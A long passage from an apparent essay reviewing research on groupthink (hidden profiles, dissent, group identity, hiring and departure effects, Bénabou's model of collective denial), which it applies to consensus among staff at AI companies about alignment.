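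Later experiments have repeatedly found the same thing. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups that had to pool their facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one member knew, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions. The proportion of the discussion they spent on those facts mattered less.

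Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. This makes sense, because repeating a fact that everyone already knows can't change anyone's mind unless they had forgotten it or thought it unimportant.

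### Why groups discuss what everyone knows

Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose that each member who knows a fact has a chance *p* of mentioning it, independently of the others. If *n* members know the fact, the chance that at least one of them mentions it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.4, a fact that only one manager knows has a 40% chance of coming up, and a fact that all three know has a chance of 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. In the example of plans A and B, the managers would on average mention 2.4 of the six facts for A and 2.4 of the three facts for B. The discussion would sound balanced, although the managers together know twice as many facts for A as for B.

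But this can't be the whole explanation. A manager will switch to A once he hears two of the four facts for A that he did not know. If each fact has a 40% chance of coming up, he will hear at least two about half the time, and real groups do much worse than that.

Stasser and Titus therefore proposed a second bias, toward facts that support what members already prefer. Such facts come to mind more easily, and people in a debate expect one another to argue for their own choice. If this bias lowered the chance that a manager mentions a fact favoring A from 40% to 20%, the chance that a colleague hears enough to switch would fall to less than one in five.

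Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, videotaped discussions in groups of three and found that the groups mentioned 79% of their shared facts and 55% of their unshared ones. The difference is large but smaller than the formula predicts. If each member had a 55% chance of mentioning any fact they knew, a fact known to all three should have come up about 91% of the time. The formula assumes that members speak independently of one another, and evidently they did not. They had also been told that each of them held some facts that the others lacked, which may have encouraged them to mention those facts.

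### Judging new facts by an old preference

People can fail to find the best option even when all the facts have been shared. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested this with individuals instead of groups. Each participant first read partial information about some job candidates, and then the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. When the first information had been misleading, most participants still failed to find the best candidate. A second experiment traced the failure to how participants judged the new facts. They thought better of facts that fitted their first preference than of facts that contradicted it.

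The discussion record could have exerted social influence, because the imaginary colleagues in it confirmed some of the facts a participant already knew. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, removed this influence in two steps. In the first experiment, the full set of facts favoured candidate A. Some participants began with information that favoured C, while the facts their imaginary colleagues confirmed favoured B. Even so, 58% of these participants stayed with C, the same proportion as stayed with B when the colleagues' confirmations supported their first choice.

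The second experiment replaced the discussion with plain lists of facts. Participants who read one list, stated a preference and then read the other two lists chose the best candidate 25% of the time. Those who read all three lists at once, without first stating a preference, were right 78% of the time. The samples were small (16 and 18 people), but the difference is too large to dismiss as chance.

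Fifteen real groups of three worked on the same task, and only one of them (7%) found the best candidate. Faulmüller and colleagues estimate that almost half of such groups would fail even if they exchanged all their facts perfectly. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If each member has a 25% chance of finding the answer, and any member who finds it can convince the others, a group fails only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.75³, or 42%.

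These results bear on collective rationalization, which Janis thought protected a group's members from anxiety. Faulmüller and colleagues suggest a more ordinary explanation. People examine a fact more closely when it contradicts what they believe, so they find more faults in it. Someone working alone and without fear could discount a warning this way, and a committee of such people would appear to be rationalizing together.

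### Disagreement before the discussion

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested whether disagreement helps a group even when none of its members is right. Earlier research had left this unclear, because a group with more varied opinions is also more likely to include someone with the right answer. The researchers designed a task with three equally attractive wrong answers, so that members could disagree without any of them being right.

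Groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates as a pilot for long-distance flights. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each student read only some of these points, which included three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad points for each of the others. After the students privately stated which candidate they preferred, the experimenters put them into groups whose members either agreed or disagreed about whom to hire.

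| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, but nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 62% |
| Control groups: every member had full information | 19 | 100% |

When every member initially preferred a wrong candidate, groups that disagreed about which one was best chose the right candidate 26% of the time, against 7% for groups that agreed. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making the discussion longer and more thorough. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of their facts, against 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. While arguing about the candidates they preferred, members also brought up facts about the right one. Groups in which all three members preferred different candidates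 did no better than groups with a single dissenter.

The gain from disagreement alone is the less certain of the two main results. It rests on 12 successes in 46 groups against two in 28, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and did not find it, although their method of creating disagreement produced the intended mix of opinions in at most 15 of their 57 groups. The benefit of having one member who is right is much larger, but the experimenters could not randomly assign people to be right. Students who preferred the best candidate despite being given misleading information may have been better judges or better arguers.

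The groups that agreed from the start show the risk of diagnosing groupthink from a record of a meeting. Members of one group mentioned no facts. They told one another whom they preferred, found that they agreed and stopped. An investigator could find several of Janis's decision defects in that meeting, even though the experimenters had only just put the students together, had not given them a leader and had not threatened them.

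### Real dissent and the devil's advocate

Janis recommended that at least one member play devil's advocate at every meeting. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that someone assigned to argue against the group has the same effect as someone who actually disagrees. In *How to Make the Best Decisions*, published by Spirituality & Health (2018), Nemeth describes a first study in which people who faced a devil's advocate seemed to convince themselves that they had been right all along. People who faced a real dissenter considered the arguments for and against their position in a more balanced way.

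Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared the effects of real dissent and three kinds of devil's advocate on the solutions people produced. The advocates differed in what people knew of their real opinions: one's opinion was unknown, one was known to disagree with the assigned position, and one was known to agree with it. Real dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three. The comparison with the last advocate is the most telling, because that advocate sincerely held the assigned view. Apparently, knowing that someone had assigned the role was enough to weaken the argument's effect.

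Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews of earlier research which found that using a devil's advocate improves group decisions, though part of the benefit may come from the structure it gives to a meeting. A devil's advocate is probably better than no opposition but worse than genuine dissent. A company that wants the benefits of dissent would then do better to appoint people who already disagree to its committees than to assign the role to someone who doesn't.

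Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether an AI system could support dissent in groups with unequal power. They put 96 people into 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Role instructions led the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior a bold one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Every group made one decision without help and one with the AI system in the chat. In half the groups, the system posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also reworded private messages from the junior and posted them as its own, to protect the junior from retaliation.

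About 80% of the final decisions followed the seniors' preference. Juniors were more satisfied when the system produced its own counterarguments, partly because they no longer felt like the only dissenter. When it passed on the juniors' messages instead, they felt less safe disagreeing than they did with no AI (3.17 against 4.25 on a seven-point scale). They had watched the seniors dismiss their arguments, and one senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

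The experiment fits Nemeth's findings, since hiding who raised an objection also hides that somebody believes it. It is weaker evidence about the quality of decisions, because neither option was correct and only 12 juniors used each version of the system. The experiment used GPT-4o, now an old model, and one participant complained that the model's questions seemed unconnected to the discussion. A newer model could probably argue better, but that would not help with seniors who ignore an argument because an AI made it.

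### Group polarization

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned. This effect, called group polarization, is the second step in Glen Whyte's explanation of fiascos. The persuasive-arguments theory of Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur attributes it to what members learn from the discussion, although people often take it as a sign that members got carried away together.

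Stasser and Titus give an example in which discussion gives every member of a group good reason to become more extreme. Three people consider option A, which has seven arguments in its favor, and option B, which has four. All three know the four arguments for B and the same four for A, and each also knows one argument for A that the others don't. Before they meet, each person counts five arguments for A and four for B, and slightly prefers A. If they tell one another everything, each will count seven for A and four for B, and strongly prefer A.

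Polarization and the failure to solve a hidden profile therefore have much in common, but they differ in the direction of the unshared arguments. Members readily bring up arguments that support what they already prefer, and the group moves further in that direction. They tend not to mention arguments that oppose their preference, so the group stays where it was or becomes surer of its mistake.

In the example, polarization brings the group closer to the full evidence. It does harm when the members' arguments are a one-sided selection of the evidence. Suppose engineers on different teams have each heard of a few successful tests of a method, while the failures went unreported. When the engineers meet, every success they describe will be new to somebody, and everyone will leave more confident. The additional successes are weak evidence that the method works, because failures were left out,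 but the engineers can't tell this from the arguments alone.

Persuasive arguments may not account for all polarization. A rival explanation, social comparison, holds that people shift because they want to hold the approved view at least as strongly as their colleagues do. Stasser and Titus's data are consistent with some such influence. In the groups where everyone had read all the information, the share of members who preferred A still rose from 67% to 85%. Members may have reminded one another of facts they had forgotten, but some may have followed the majority.

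Early disagreement also seems to limit polarization. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite studies in which groups whose members disagreed at the start polarized less, were less overconfident and were less likely to underestimate risks.

### Where this account meets Janis's

The information account explains two of Janis's antecedents differently. One is insulation, which matters because a group can't pool facts that none of its members has. The advisers who approved the Bay of Pigs invasion could have shared everything they knew and still not learned what the State Department's Cuba desk thought about the chance of an uprising. An insulated group needs outsiders more than it needs franker discussion, and the same would apply to an insulated group inside an AI company.

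A leader who speaks first gives members a preference before they have heard the facts, and the experiments by Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that they then judge the facts by it. In Flowers's exercise about the ageing teacher, which was in effect an early test of this, groups with closed leaders used fewer of the facts scattered among the players. But a leader can also make people afraid to speak. Leana found that members of groups with directive leaders privately agreed less with the chosen solution, which the information account doesn't predict, so leaders probably do harm in both ways.

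The two theories differ on cohesiveness and stress, since a hidden profile requires neither. Friendship may even help groups share information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups of three a set of clues and asked them to identify the culprit in a crime. Strangers did best when everyone had all the clues. When each member held some clues alone, groups that included people who knew one another did better, because they pooled what they knew while strangers tended to combine their opinions. This agrees with Leana's finding that students who had worked together censored themselves less. It is the opposite of what Janis's main principle predicts, although the effect of closeness may also depend on whether the group's norms favour critical discussion.

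What members thought before and during a meeting is the most useful evidence of whether they censored themselves or simply failed to share information. Schlesinger had doubts about the invasion, so missing information can't explain his silence. A manager who prefers plan B has no doubt to suppress, and may not realise that her colleagues don't know the two facts she knows about plan A. Unshared information is a better explanation for Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara, who never compared their assumptions about the invasion.

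An investigator could also give every member all the facts and see whether the consensus survives. If it rested only on members having different facts, it should weaken, whereas any pressure to agree would remain. But the result may depend on when members get the facts. In the Faulmüller experiment, most people who received the remaining facts after stating a preference kept to their mistake, even though nobody pressed them. A consensus that survives new evidence is not proof of groupthink.

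### Tasks with a right answer and judgements without one

These experiments take an hour or two, and their results depend on someone knowing which option is best. Stasser and Titus specified that "best" meant only the candidate whom most of the group's combined information supported. Such a candidate might still turn out to be a bad president. The researchers had chosen the facts and checked beforehand that other students rated them as good, bad or neutral. In most serious decisions, people disagree about both the facts and how much each one matters.

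A hidden profile is an unusual arrangement, which experimenters construct so that the shared facts mislead and the unshared facts point to the right answer. Outside the laboratory, a fact may be widely known because it is important or because several people have checked it, and then it makes sense to give it extra weight. The experiments show that scattered information can produce a confident, mistaken consensus, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice.

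Some differences make the laboratory task easier than real decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that choosing him could win them a music voucher. A real committee that agrees after five minutes has no experimenter to hint that it may have missed something. Other differences make the laboratory task harder. Real committees can keep their notes, consult documents and return to a question weeks later, while most of these students had to decide from memory in a single conversation.

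The resemblance is weakest for questions such as whether developers will align very capable AI systems in time. Groups with full information chose the best pilot every time, but people who have read the same alignment research can still disagree about what it implies for systems that nobody has built. Pooling what they know may therefore not produce an answer, let alone one that anybody can check, but it could still show whether a consensus depended on missing information. A company could ask staff to write down privately the strongest evidence they know on each side, circulate the lists, and ask again how confident they are. If many people changed their minds, they had probably agreed partly because they did not know what their colleagues knew.

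## Experiments on group identity and norms

When experimenters treated cohesiveness as friendship or compatibility, it had little effect on how well groups decided. Some social psychologists think this was the wrong kind of closeness to study, and that what matters is whether people see themselves as members of the group and what the group expects of them. Experiments based on this idea have produced some of the better evidence for groupthink, but also evidence that committed members may be the ones who speak up against it.

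### From liking to belonging

Social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to. The textbook chapter *The Psychology of Groups* describes the self as a "we" as well as a "me". When people have a group membership in mind, they think less about their own traits and more about what members have in common, and they tend to follow the group's norms. They also want to think well of the group, because its standing affects how they see themselves. Social identification is the degree to which people define themselves as members of a group.

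This changes what cohesiveness means. A football supporter can feel attached to thousands of fellow supporters he has never met. Marlene Turner (not the John Turner of the theory) and her colleagues point out that asking a student to bring friends to an experiment, as Flowers did, doesn't ensure that the friends see themselves as a group. By the new definition, Nixon's aides could have been cohesive even though they quarrelled.

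In 1998 Michael Hogg and Sarah Hains compared friendship with identification with the group, and found that symptoms of groupthink were more closely related to identification. This would help explain why Flowers's groups of friends did no worse than groups of strangers. It also makes Bernthal and Insko's experiment, in which commitment to the task seemed harmless, less reassuring, because people who care about an organisation's mission often identify with the organisation too.

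### A group name and a video camera

In three experiments published in 1992, Turner and colleagues tried to create a sense of group membership and then threaten it. In the first, they put 180 students into groups of three. Some groups received a name, such as Barracuda or Rattler, which members wore on tags, and spent five minutes listing what they had in common. The others had no name and listed their differences.

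The researchers told some groups that a video camera was recording them, and that tapes of groups that worked badly would serve as examples in training sessions on campus and at companies. They told the rest that they were only trying out a new case, and put no camera in the room.

Every group then advised a factory that made instrument panels for cars. Output had fallen because work kept piling up in front of Joe, an ageing worker with limited abilities. The researchers scored the advice on an existing seven-point scale. Hiring more workers, which the case ruled out, scored 1. Removing Joe from his position, the answer groups tend to settle on if they don't look further, scored 3. Rotating the workers every hour so that work didn't pile up scored 7.

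| Condition | Quality of solution (out of 7) | Stress members reported (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| High cohesion, high threat | 2.39 | 2.47 |
| High cohesion, low threat | 3.40 | 2.01 |
| Low cohesion, high threat | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| Low cohesion, low threat | 2.32 | 2.38 |

Cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis would predict. But groups with neither cohesion nor a threat did just as badly, so the risk doesn't simply rise with the number of antecedents. Janis had suggested that members of loose groups with nothing at stake bargain against one another instead of solving the problem. A more mundane possibility is that the students in these three-person groups didn't try very hard, because they had just listed their differences and weren't being filmed.

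The most relevant comparison for groupthink is between cohesive groups with and without a threat. The threatened groups scored about one point lower, but that difference was not statistically significant by itself in this experiment.

It was also unclear whether the first experiment had created the cohesion and stress the researchers intended. Members of named groups did not report feeling more cohesive than other students, and the camera did not consistently raise stress. In the second experiment, the researchers repeated only the naming exercise, with 72 students, and asked more specific questions. On two established scales, members of named groups reported somewhat more cohesion (17.6 against 15.2 on a scale from 3 to 21). The questions from the first experiment again showed no difference, so they were probably too vague.

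Stress may explain these results more simply than groupthink does. Members reported the most stress in the two conditions that produced the worst solutions, so stress might have impaired their thinking whether or not they cared about the group. Turner and colleagues rejected a related explanation, partly because a further analysis of the ratings did not support it. Members also gave these ratings after they had finished, so some may have felt tense because they sensed that they had done badly.

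### An excuse for failing

The third experiment provides better evidence against the stress explanation. It draws on research into self-handicapping, in which people who doubt their ability arrange an excuse before they start. For example, a student who goes out drinking the night before an exam can blame a bad mark on the hangover. In a 1981 study, people who had just failed to solve impossible anagrams did worse on the next set, unless the experimenter played music and described it as distracting. When they could blame the music, they apparently no longer needed to protect their self-esteem by doing badly.

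Turner and colleagues reasoned that a group might protect its image in the same way. They gave 41 groups the naming exercise and the factory problem. Some groups faced no threat. For others, the threat was signing a release form that allowed the researchers to show their tape. A third set faced the same threat but worked with synthesiser music playing, which the researchers told them would probably harm their performance. A sign in view of the camera announced the music, so anyone watching the tape would know about it. In a pretest with 40 groups, the music had not affected performance.

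Threatened groups without an excuse averaged 2.17 for decision quality, against 3.66 for groups without a threat. Threatened groups with an excuse averaged 3.68, although their members reported just as much stress, so stress alone doesn't easily explain the bad decisions.

The researchers therefore interpret groupthink as "social identity maintenance". On this view, members share a favourable image of their group, and when something threatens that image, they protect it together and make a worse decision as a result. Unlike Janis's account, this one doesn't require members to like each other. They only need to care about how the group looks to themselves and to others.

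How the students protected the image is less clear. If they had avoided a fair test of their ability by not trying, they should have finished early. But threatened groups without an excuse took about 26 minutes, compared with 20 for groups without a threat. The symptoms of groupthink don't explain much either, because they weren't strongest in cohesive groups under threat in either experiment. In the first experiment, threatened members even said they were slightly less annoyed by dissenters.

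In the first experiment, members listed the solutions they had discussed and rejected. In cohesive groups under threat, the rejected solutions averaged 2.93 on the seven-point scale, compared with 2.39 for the adopted ones. These groups may have thought of better solutions and turned them down, which suggests that the failure came late in the discussion. The evidence is weak, because the researchers did not test the difference and members listed the rejected solutions from memory.

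If the identity account is right, some of Janis's remedies could backfire, because a second-chance meeting, an outside expert or a devil's advocate may make members feel that the group is under attack. *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1994) therefore recommended both reducing the pressure to protect the group's identity and stimulating intellectual conflict. To reduce that pressure, a manager might say at the outset that the problem is hard enough that even a good team could fail to solve it.

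This advice seems to conflict with Kroon's finding that groups decided better when they had to answer for their decisions. The two results may be compatible, because having to explain a decision to someone differs from expecting strangers to watch a tape of one's failure. None of these experiments compared the two directly, so a company that offered its teams excuses might weaken their accountability without improving their judgement.

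The evidence for identity maintenance is still limited. The third experiment had about 14 groups in each condition, and the follow-up came from two of the same researchers, Turner and Pratkanis. In *Preventing Groupthink Risk through Deliberative Discussion* (2014), they again found that cohesive groups under a collective threat produced poorer solutions. *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* describes a simulated conflict involving 31 groups of male students. Groups that perceived a large increase in threat solved problems less well, whether their cohesion rose or stayed stable, so threat may impair problem solving even when it doesn't bring members closer.

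### Staying with a failing project

A shared identity may also make it harder for people to give up on a struggling project. Haslam, Jetten, Webley and colleagues (2006), in *Sticking to our guns*, ran two experiments about an organisation's project that met growing difficulties over three phases. They led some participants to think of themselves as members of a group and others as individuals. Those who saw themselves as group members kept their faith in the project and continued to fund it, while the others lost faith and reduced their funding.

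Critics suspect something similar of AI companies, where staff might discount signs of trouble because the project is theirs. The evidence that identification makes people persist is fairly strong, since the researchers created the difference in identity instead of only measuring it. But the experiments don't show that people persist too long, because many difficult projects that eventually succeed go through a period when a detached observer would have stopped funding them.

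How outsiders treat a group may also matter. Thompson, Kray and colleagues (1998) compared groups of friends with groups of people who were not friends, and varied whether authorities treated them with respect. Cohesive groups that received little respect were more likely than the others to commit further to a losing course of action. This fits the identity account, because disrespect threatens a group's image.

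Members also identified more strongly with their group after working on these tasks, so persisting with a project may strengthen identification as well as result from it. If a company's most committed employees were also its most optimistic, an investigator would not know whether the commitment or the optimism came first.

### What the group expects

If identification makes people follow a group's norms, its effect should depend on what those norms are. For example, on a team of auditors where people earn respect by finding errors in one another's work, a new member who wanted to belong would start looking for errors.

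Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), in *Quality of decision making and group norms*, ran two studies of group norms with a version of Stasser and Titus's hidden profile task. They encouraged a norm of maintaining consensus in some groups and a norm of critical thought in others. Only the critical norm improved the groups' decisions. Groups with a consensus norm placed more value on facts that everyone already knew, which appears to explain much of the difference in decision quality.

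In the second study, the norms had no effect on decisions that people made individually, so the critical norm seems to have changed how members treated what they heard from one another. If it had simply made people think harder, they should also have done better alone. A group can therefore reduce its members' tendency to overvalue shared information without the members becoming less close.

Students who have just met may adopt a new norm more readily than colleagues with settled habits. *Normative interventions, emergent cognition and decision rationality* partly addresses this concern, reporting that norm-setting interventions led 40 established groups to make more rational decisions. In another study, which used a more realistic task, groups of managers who received such interventions made better decisions than groups that did not.

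These results make norms a more promising antecedent of groupthink than cohesiveness. To judge whether a company's safety team was at risk of groupthink, it would help more to know whether its members gained or lost standing for finding a flaw in the company's plans than to know how well they got on.

### Members who object because they belong

The psychologist Dominic Packer has argued that strong identification with a group can itself be a reason to dissent. In the normative conflict model he set out in *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), strongly identified members usually conform, but they will challenge a norm when it conflicts with another standard they consider important, particularly if they think the norm harms the group.

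The model distinguishes dissent (challenging a norm to change it) from disengagement (distancing oneself from the group). Someone who cares little about a group and sees it going wrong can ignore the problem or leave. Speaking up risks ridicule or rejection, and members who care about the group have more reason to take that risk.

In a 2009 study, Packer examined how strongly people identified with a group, how worried they privately were about one of its norms, and whether they expected other members to agree with them. Worried members who identified strongly with the group expressed more concern in public, whether or not they expected agreement. This counts against theories that people stay silent mainly because they believe nobody shares their doubts.

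In two of four more studies, Packer and Chasteen (2010) asked people to think about how a norm could harm either their group or individuals. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent only after thinking about harm to the group. A later paper, *To dissent and protect*, similarly found that strong identifiers who disagreed with a norm were more willing than weak identifiers to say so, but only when the norm made them anxious about the group's future.

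Packer often used an online chat room where participants believed they were talking to fellow students. *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (Packer, 2010) describes one such study, with 33 students at Ohio State University. The students saw enthusiastic messages about drinking on campus, which the experimenter had written, and had to reply to one of them. About a third expressed disagreement.

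Identification alone made no difference in that study. Packer expected this because identification should matter only for people who think the norm harms the group. Personality did matter, and the students most likely to disagree were both open to new ideas and conscientious, though even they disagreed only about half the time. Packer's explanation is that dissent requires both an unusual opinion and the drive to express it.

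Telling three strangers online that students drink too much is less risky than telling a chief executive that the company's main plan won't work, because the chat room had no boss and nobody in it could lose a salary. The studies therefore give a reason to expect loyal members to dissent, but they don't measure how much of that dissent would remain in a workplace.

Packer's findings can be reconciled with the identity account of groupthink, because Turner and colleagues threatened a group's image from outside, while Packer's participants thought the group was harming itself. However, a single objection can both protect a group's purpose and damage its image. Schlesinger may have written his memorandum to Kennedy to criticise the Bay of Pigs plan without openly breaking with the group.

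Identification may also have opposite effects at different stages. The people who dissented in Packer's studies had already concluded that something was wrong. Experiments by Haslam and colleagues suggest that people who think of themselves as members are slower to reach that conclusion. A committed employee of an AI company might then be late to notice a problem but more willing than others to speak up about it. If so, a survey that measured only how strongly staff identified with the company couldn't predict whether they would conform.

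### If groupthink is everywhere

In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron drew on research about identity and norms to propose a much broader theory of groupthink than Janis's. He agreed with Janis that groups suppress dissent, overestimate their consensus and grow more extreme, but he didn't think this required a crisis, an insulated committee or unusual closeness. He proposed three conditions: members identify with the group, the group has a salient norm (one that is obvious to them at the time), and they lack confidence in their own judgement of the question.

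All three conditions are common. For example, a new employee at her first planning meeting may be proud of the job, see within minutes that everyone likes the plan, and know less about the subject than her colleagues. She will probably keep a vague doubt to herself, even if nobody has pressed her and little depends on the decision. Baron's theory is called the ubiquity model because it implies that the symptoms of groupthink should appear in all sorts of ordinary groups.

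The third condition is compatible with Glen Whyte's theory, which blames excessive confidence in the group. A person who doubts her own judgement may defer to colleagues because she trusts theirs, and a team of such people could be very confident as a group.

Baron's model could explain the weak results of earlier experiments. Strangers in a laboratory quickly learn that they are a group, hear what the others think and face an unfamiliar problem. If this is enough to produce groupthink, making some of them friends will add little. This is plausible but convenient, because it counts the failure to find an effect of cohesiveness as support for a different version of the theory. A fairer test would be to remove one of Baron's conditions, for example by training members until they trust their own judgement, and check whether they disagree more. The Postmes experiment comes close to such a test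 for norms, and its results fit the model.

If the symptoms of groupthink are as widespread as Baron argues, however, they can't explain much about why some groups fail and others don't. Suppose that one decision in five fails, and that the symptoms appear in 90% of the groups that fail and 80% of those that succeed. An investigator who finds the symptoms in a group should raise their estimate of the chance that its decision will fail from 20% to only 22%. If the symptoms appeared in just 20% of successful groups, the same finding would raise the estimate to 53%.

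A common condition can still do harm. Tiredness causes crashes even though many tired drivers get home safely. But to explain why one tired driver crashed and another did not, we need to know how tired each was, or what else differed between their journeys. Baron's model would similarly need evidence that failing groups have stronger symptoms than successful ones or differ from them in some other way.

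The most likely other difference is what the members believed at the start. Pressure toward agreement often strengthens whatever view most members already hold, which helps a group that is right and harms one that began with a bad plan. The reasons so many members first favoured the bad plan therefore explain much of the failure. Those reasons depend on what the members knew and how they came to be in the group.

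Baron's conditions would also apply to people who are pessimistic about alignment. A research group whose members expect AI companies to fail at it may have a strong identity, an obvious norm and many junior members who doubt their own judgement. Symptoms of groupthink at an AI company would therefore not show that its staff were more likely than their critics to be wrong.

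## Agreement produced by hiring, departures and incentives

Almost everyone in a company may share an opinion because they already held it when they applied. They may also have come to hold it because their money and careers depend on it, or they may only seem to agree because doubters keep quiet. All three can happen without a close-knit group that wants to agree. Each explanation predicts something different about what staff privately think, how newcomers' views change and who leaves.

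### Who joins and who leaves

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's character comes mainly from the people in it. In his attraction-selection-attrition theory, people apply to organisations they expect to suit them, employers hire the applicants who seem to fit, and those who don't fit tend to leave, so the members gradually become more alike. Most tests of the theory have measured personality, but the original version also covered attitudes and values.

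Suppose 1,000 engineers might join an AI company, 500 of them optimistic about alignment and 500 pessimistic. If 40% of the optimists and 10% of the pessimists join, the company has 200 optimists and 50 pessimists, so 80% of its staff are optimists. If 10% of the optimists and 30% of the pessimists then leave within a year, 180 optimists and 35 pessimists remain. The share of optimists has risen to about 84%, though nobody has changed their mind.

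The odds that an employee is an optimist come from multiplying three ratios:

odds among staff = odds among candidates × ratio of joining rates × ratio of staying rates

Here that is 1 × (0.4 ÷ 0.1) × (0.9 ÷ 0.7), or about 5.1 to 1. Hiring matters much more than departures in the first year, but the effect of departures grows over time. If the company recruited from a similar pool every year and people kept leaving at the same rates, the share of optimists would settle at about 92%.

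In the example, staff who have stayed a year are more optimistic than new recruits (84% against 80%), and an investigator could easily conclude that the company had persuaded them. To check, the investigator would have to follow the same people over time. Former employees are also a poor guide to the views of those who stayed, because pessimists make up 43% of those who leave but only about 16% of those who stay.

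A selection effect doesn't show that the optimists are wrong. Engineers who know the research best might be both more optimistic and more likely to apply.

### Field tests of selection

*Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) tested the theory on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations. Managers' personalities differed between organisations more than chance would produce, even after allowing for industry. *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, a later European study, found that the organisation accounted for 24% of the variance in personality scores, or 16% after allowing for industry. The effect is sizeable but leaves most of the variance unexplained.

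The test also showed only that organisations differ from one another. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* that if those differences are large enough, such a test will support the theory even when the people within each organisation vary widely. The European study therefore measured agreement within organisations directly, using 2,745 managers from 165 organisations. Agreement was fairly low, at 10–39%, compared with 56–68% among managers from the same country.

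Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, note that personality and values also influence which occupation people choose, and so which units of a company they end up in. In *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*, Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 people in eight organisations and eight occupations. They found that people in the same organisation had similar personalities, as did people in the same occupation. To learn whether an AI company selects optimists, an investigator should therefore compare its researchers with machine-learning researchers elsewhere rather than with the general public, who differ from them in too many other ways.

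Oh and colleagues followed organisations over time, which earlier tests had not done. Members became more alike, to varying degrees, and the employer's choice of whom to hire contributed more to this than people's choices to apply or leave. Studies of only one of these stages have found less evidence of such sorting. In *Do People Make the Place?*, participants had to choose between job offers from two organisations. Those who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* examined who stays and found no support for the hypothesis.

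The effect on personality therefore seems real but modest, and people with similar personalities can still disagree about alignment. *Embedding Leader Characteristics* (Giberson, Resick and Dickson, 2005) is more relevant because it examined whether members of an organisation share values as well as personality traits, and whether both are related to the characteristics of its top leaders. Selection for a particular belief could be stronger than selection for personality if a company publishes its position, since applicants can read it and interviewers can ask about it. None of these studies measured selection for a particular belief.

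### When colleagues' denial makes the truth worse

A financial interest can lead people to say things they don't believe, as Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers may have done to keep their influence. It can also lead people to believe those things. Psychologists call reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true motivated reasoning. In *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modeled mathematically when motivated reasoning spreads between colleagues.

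The model has three stages:

1. Everyone receives the same news about a joint project. If the news is bad, each person either accepts it or dismisses it.
2. Those who accept bad news stop working on the project, and those who dismiss it carry on, at a personal cost *c*. While they wait for the result, people enjoy hope or suffer dread, depending on the outcome they expect. The number *s* measures how much these feelings matter to them.
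3. The project ends, and each person receives a payoff:

payoff = *v* × [*a* × own effort + (1 − *a*) × colleagues' average effort]

Effort is 1 for someone who carries on and 0 for someone who stops. The value of the project, *v*, equals *G* if the news was good and *B* if it was bad. *G* is positive. *B* is positive if the project is still worth something to the group and negative if carrying on does damage. The number *a* is the weight of a person's own effort in their payoff, so 1 − *a* measures how much they depend on their colleagues.

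Now take an employee who has just heard bad news, and let *d* be the share of her colleagues who are in denial. If she accepts the news, she stops working, but her colleagues in denial do not, so she expects a payoff of (1 − *a*) × *d* × *B*. If she convinces herself that the news was good, she expects everyone to work on a good project, which gives *G*. Denial therefore improves the future she imagines by

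*G* − (1 − *a*) × *d* × *B*

If *B* is negative, this difference grows as more colleagues go into denial, because they make the true outcome worse and so more painful to accept. Denial then spreads. If *B* is positive, the difference shrinks, because colleagues who ignore the bad news are still doing something useful. That makes the news easier to accept, which limits how far denial spreads. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle and uses it to distinguish harmful groupthink from useful morale.

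An invented example shows how much colleagues can matter. Let *G* be 10, *B* be −10, *a* and *s* both one half, and *c* be 1. An employee in denial loses 6, of which 1 is wasted effort and 5 is the damage her own work does her. If all her colleagues are realists, denial improves her imagined future by 10. Since feelings count for half, this is worth 5 to her, less than the 6 she would lose, so she accepts the bad news. If they are all in denial, the improvement is 15, which is worth 7.5, so she joins them. If *B* were +4 instead, her colleagues' denial would reduce the improvement from 10 to 8.

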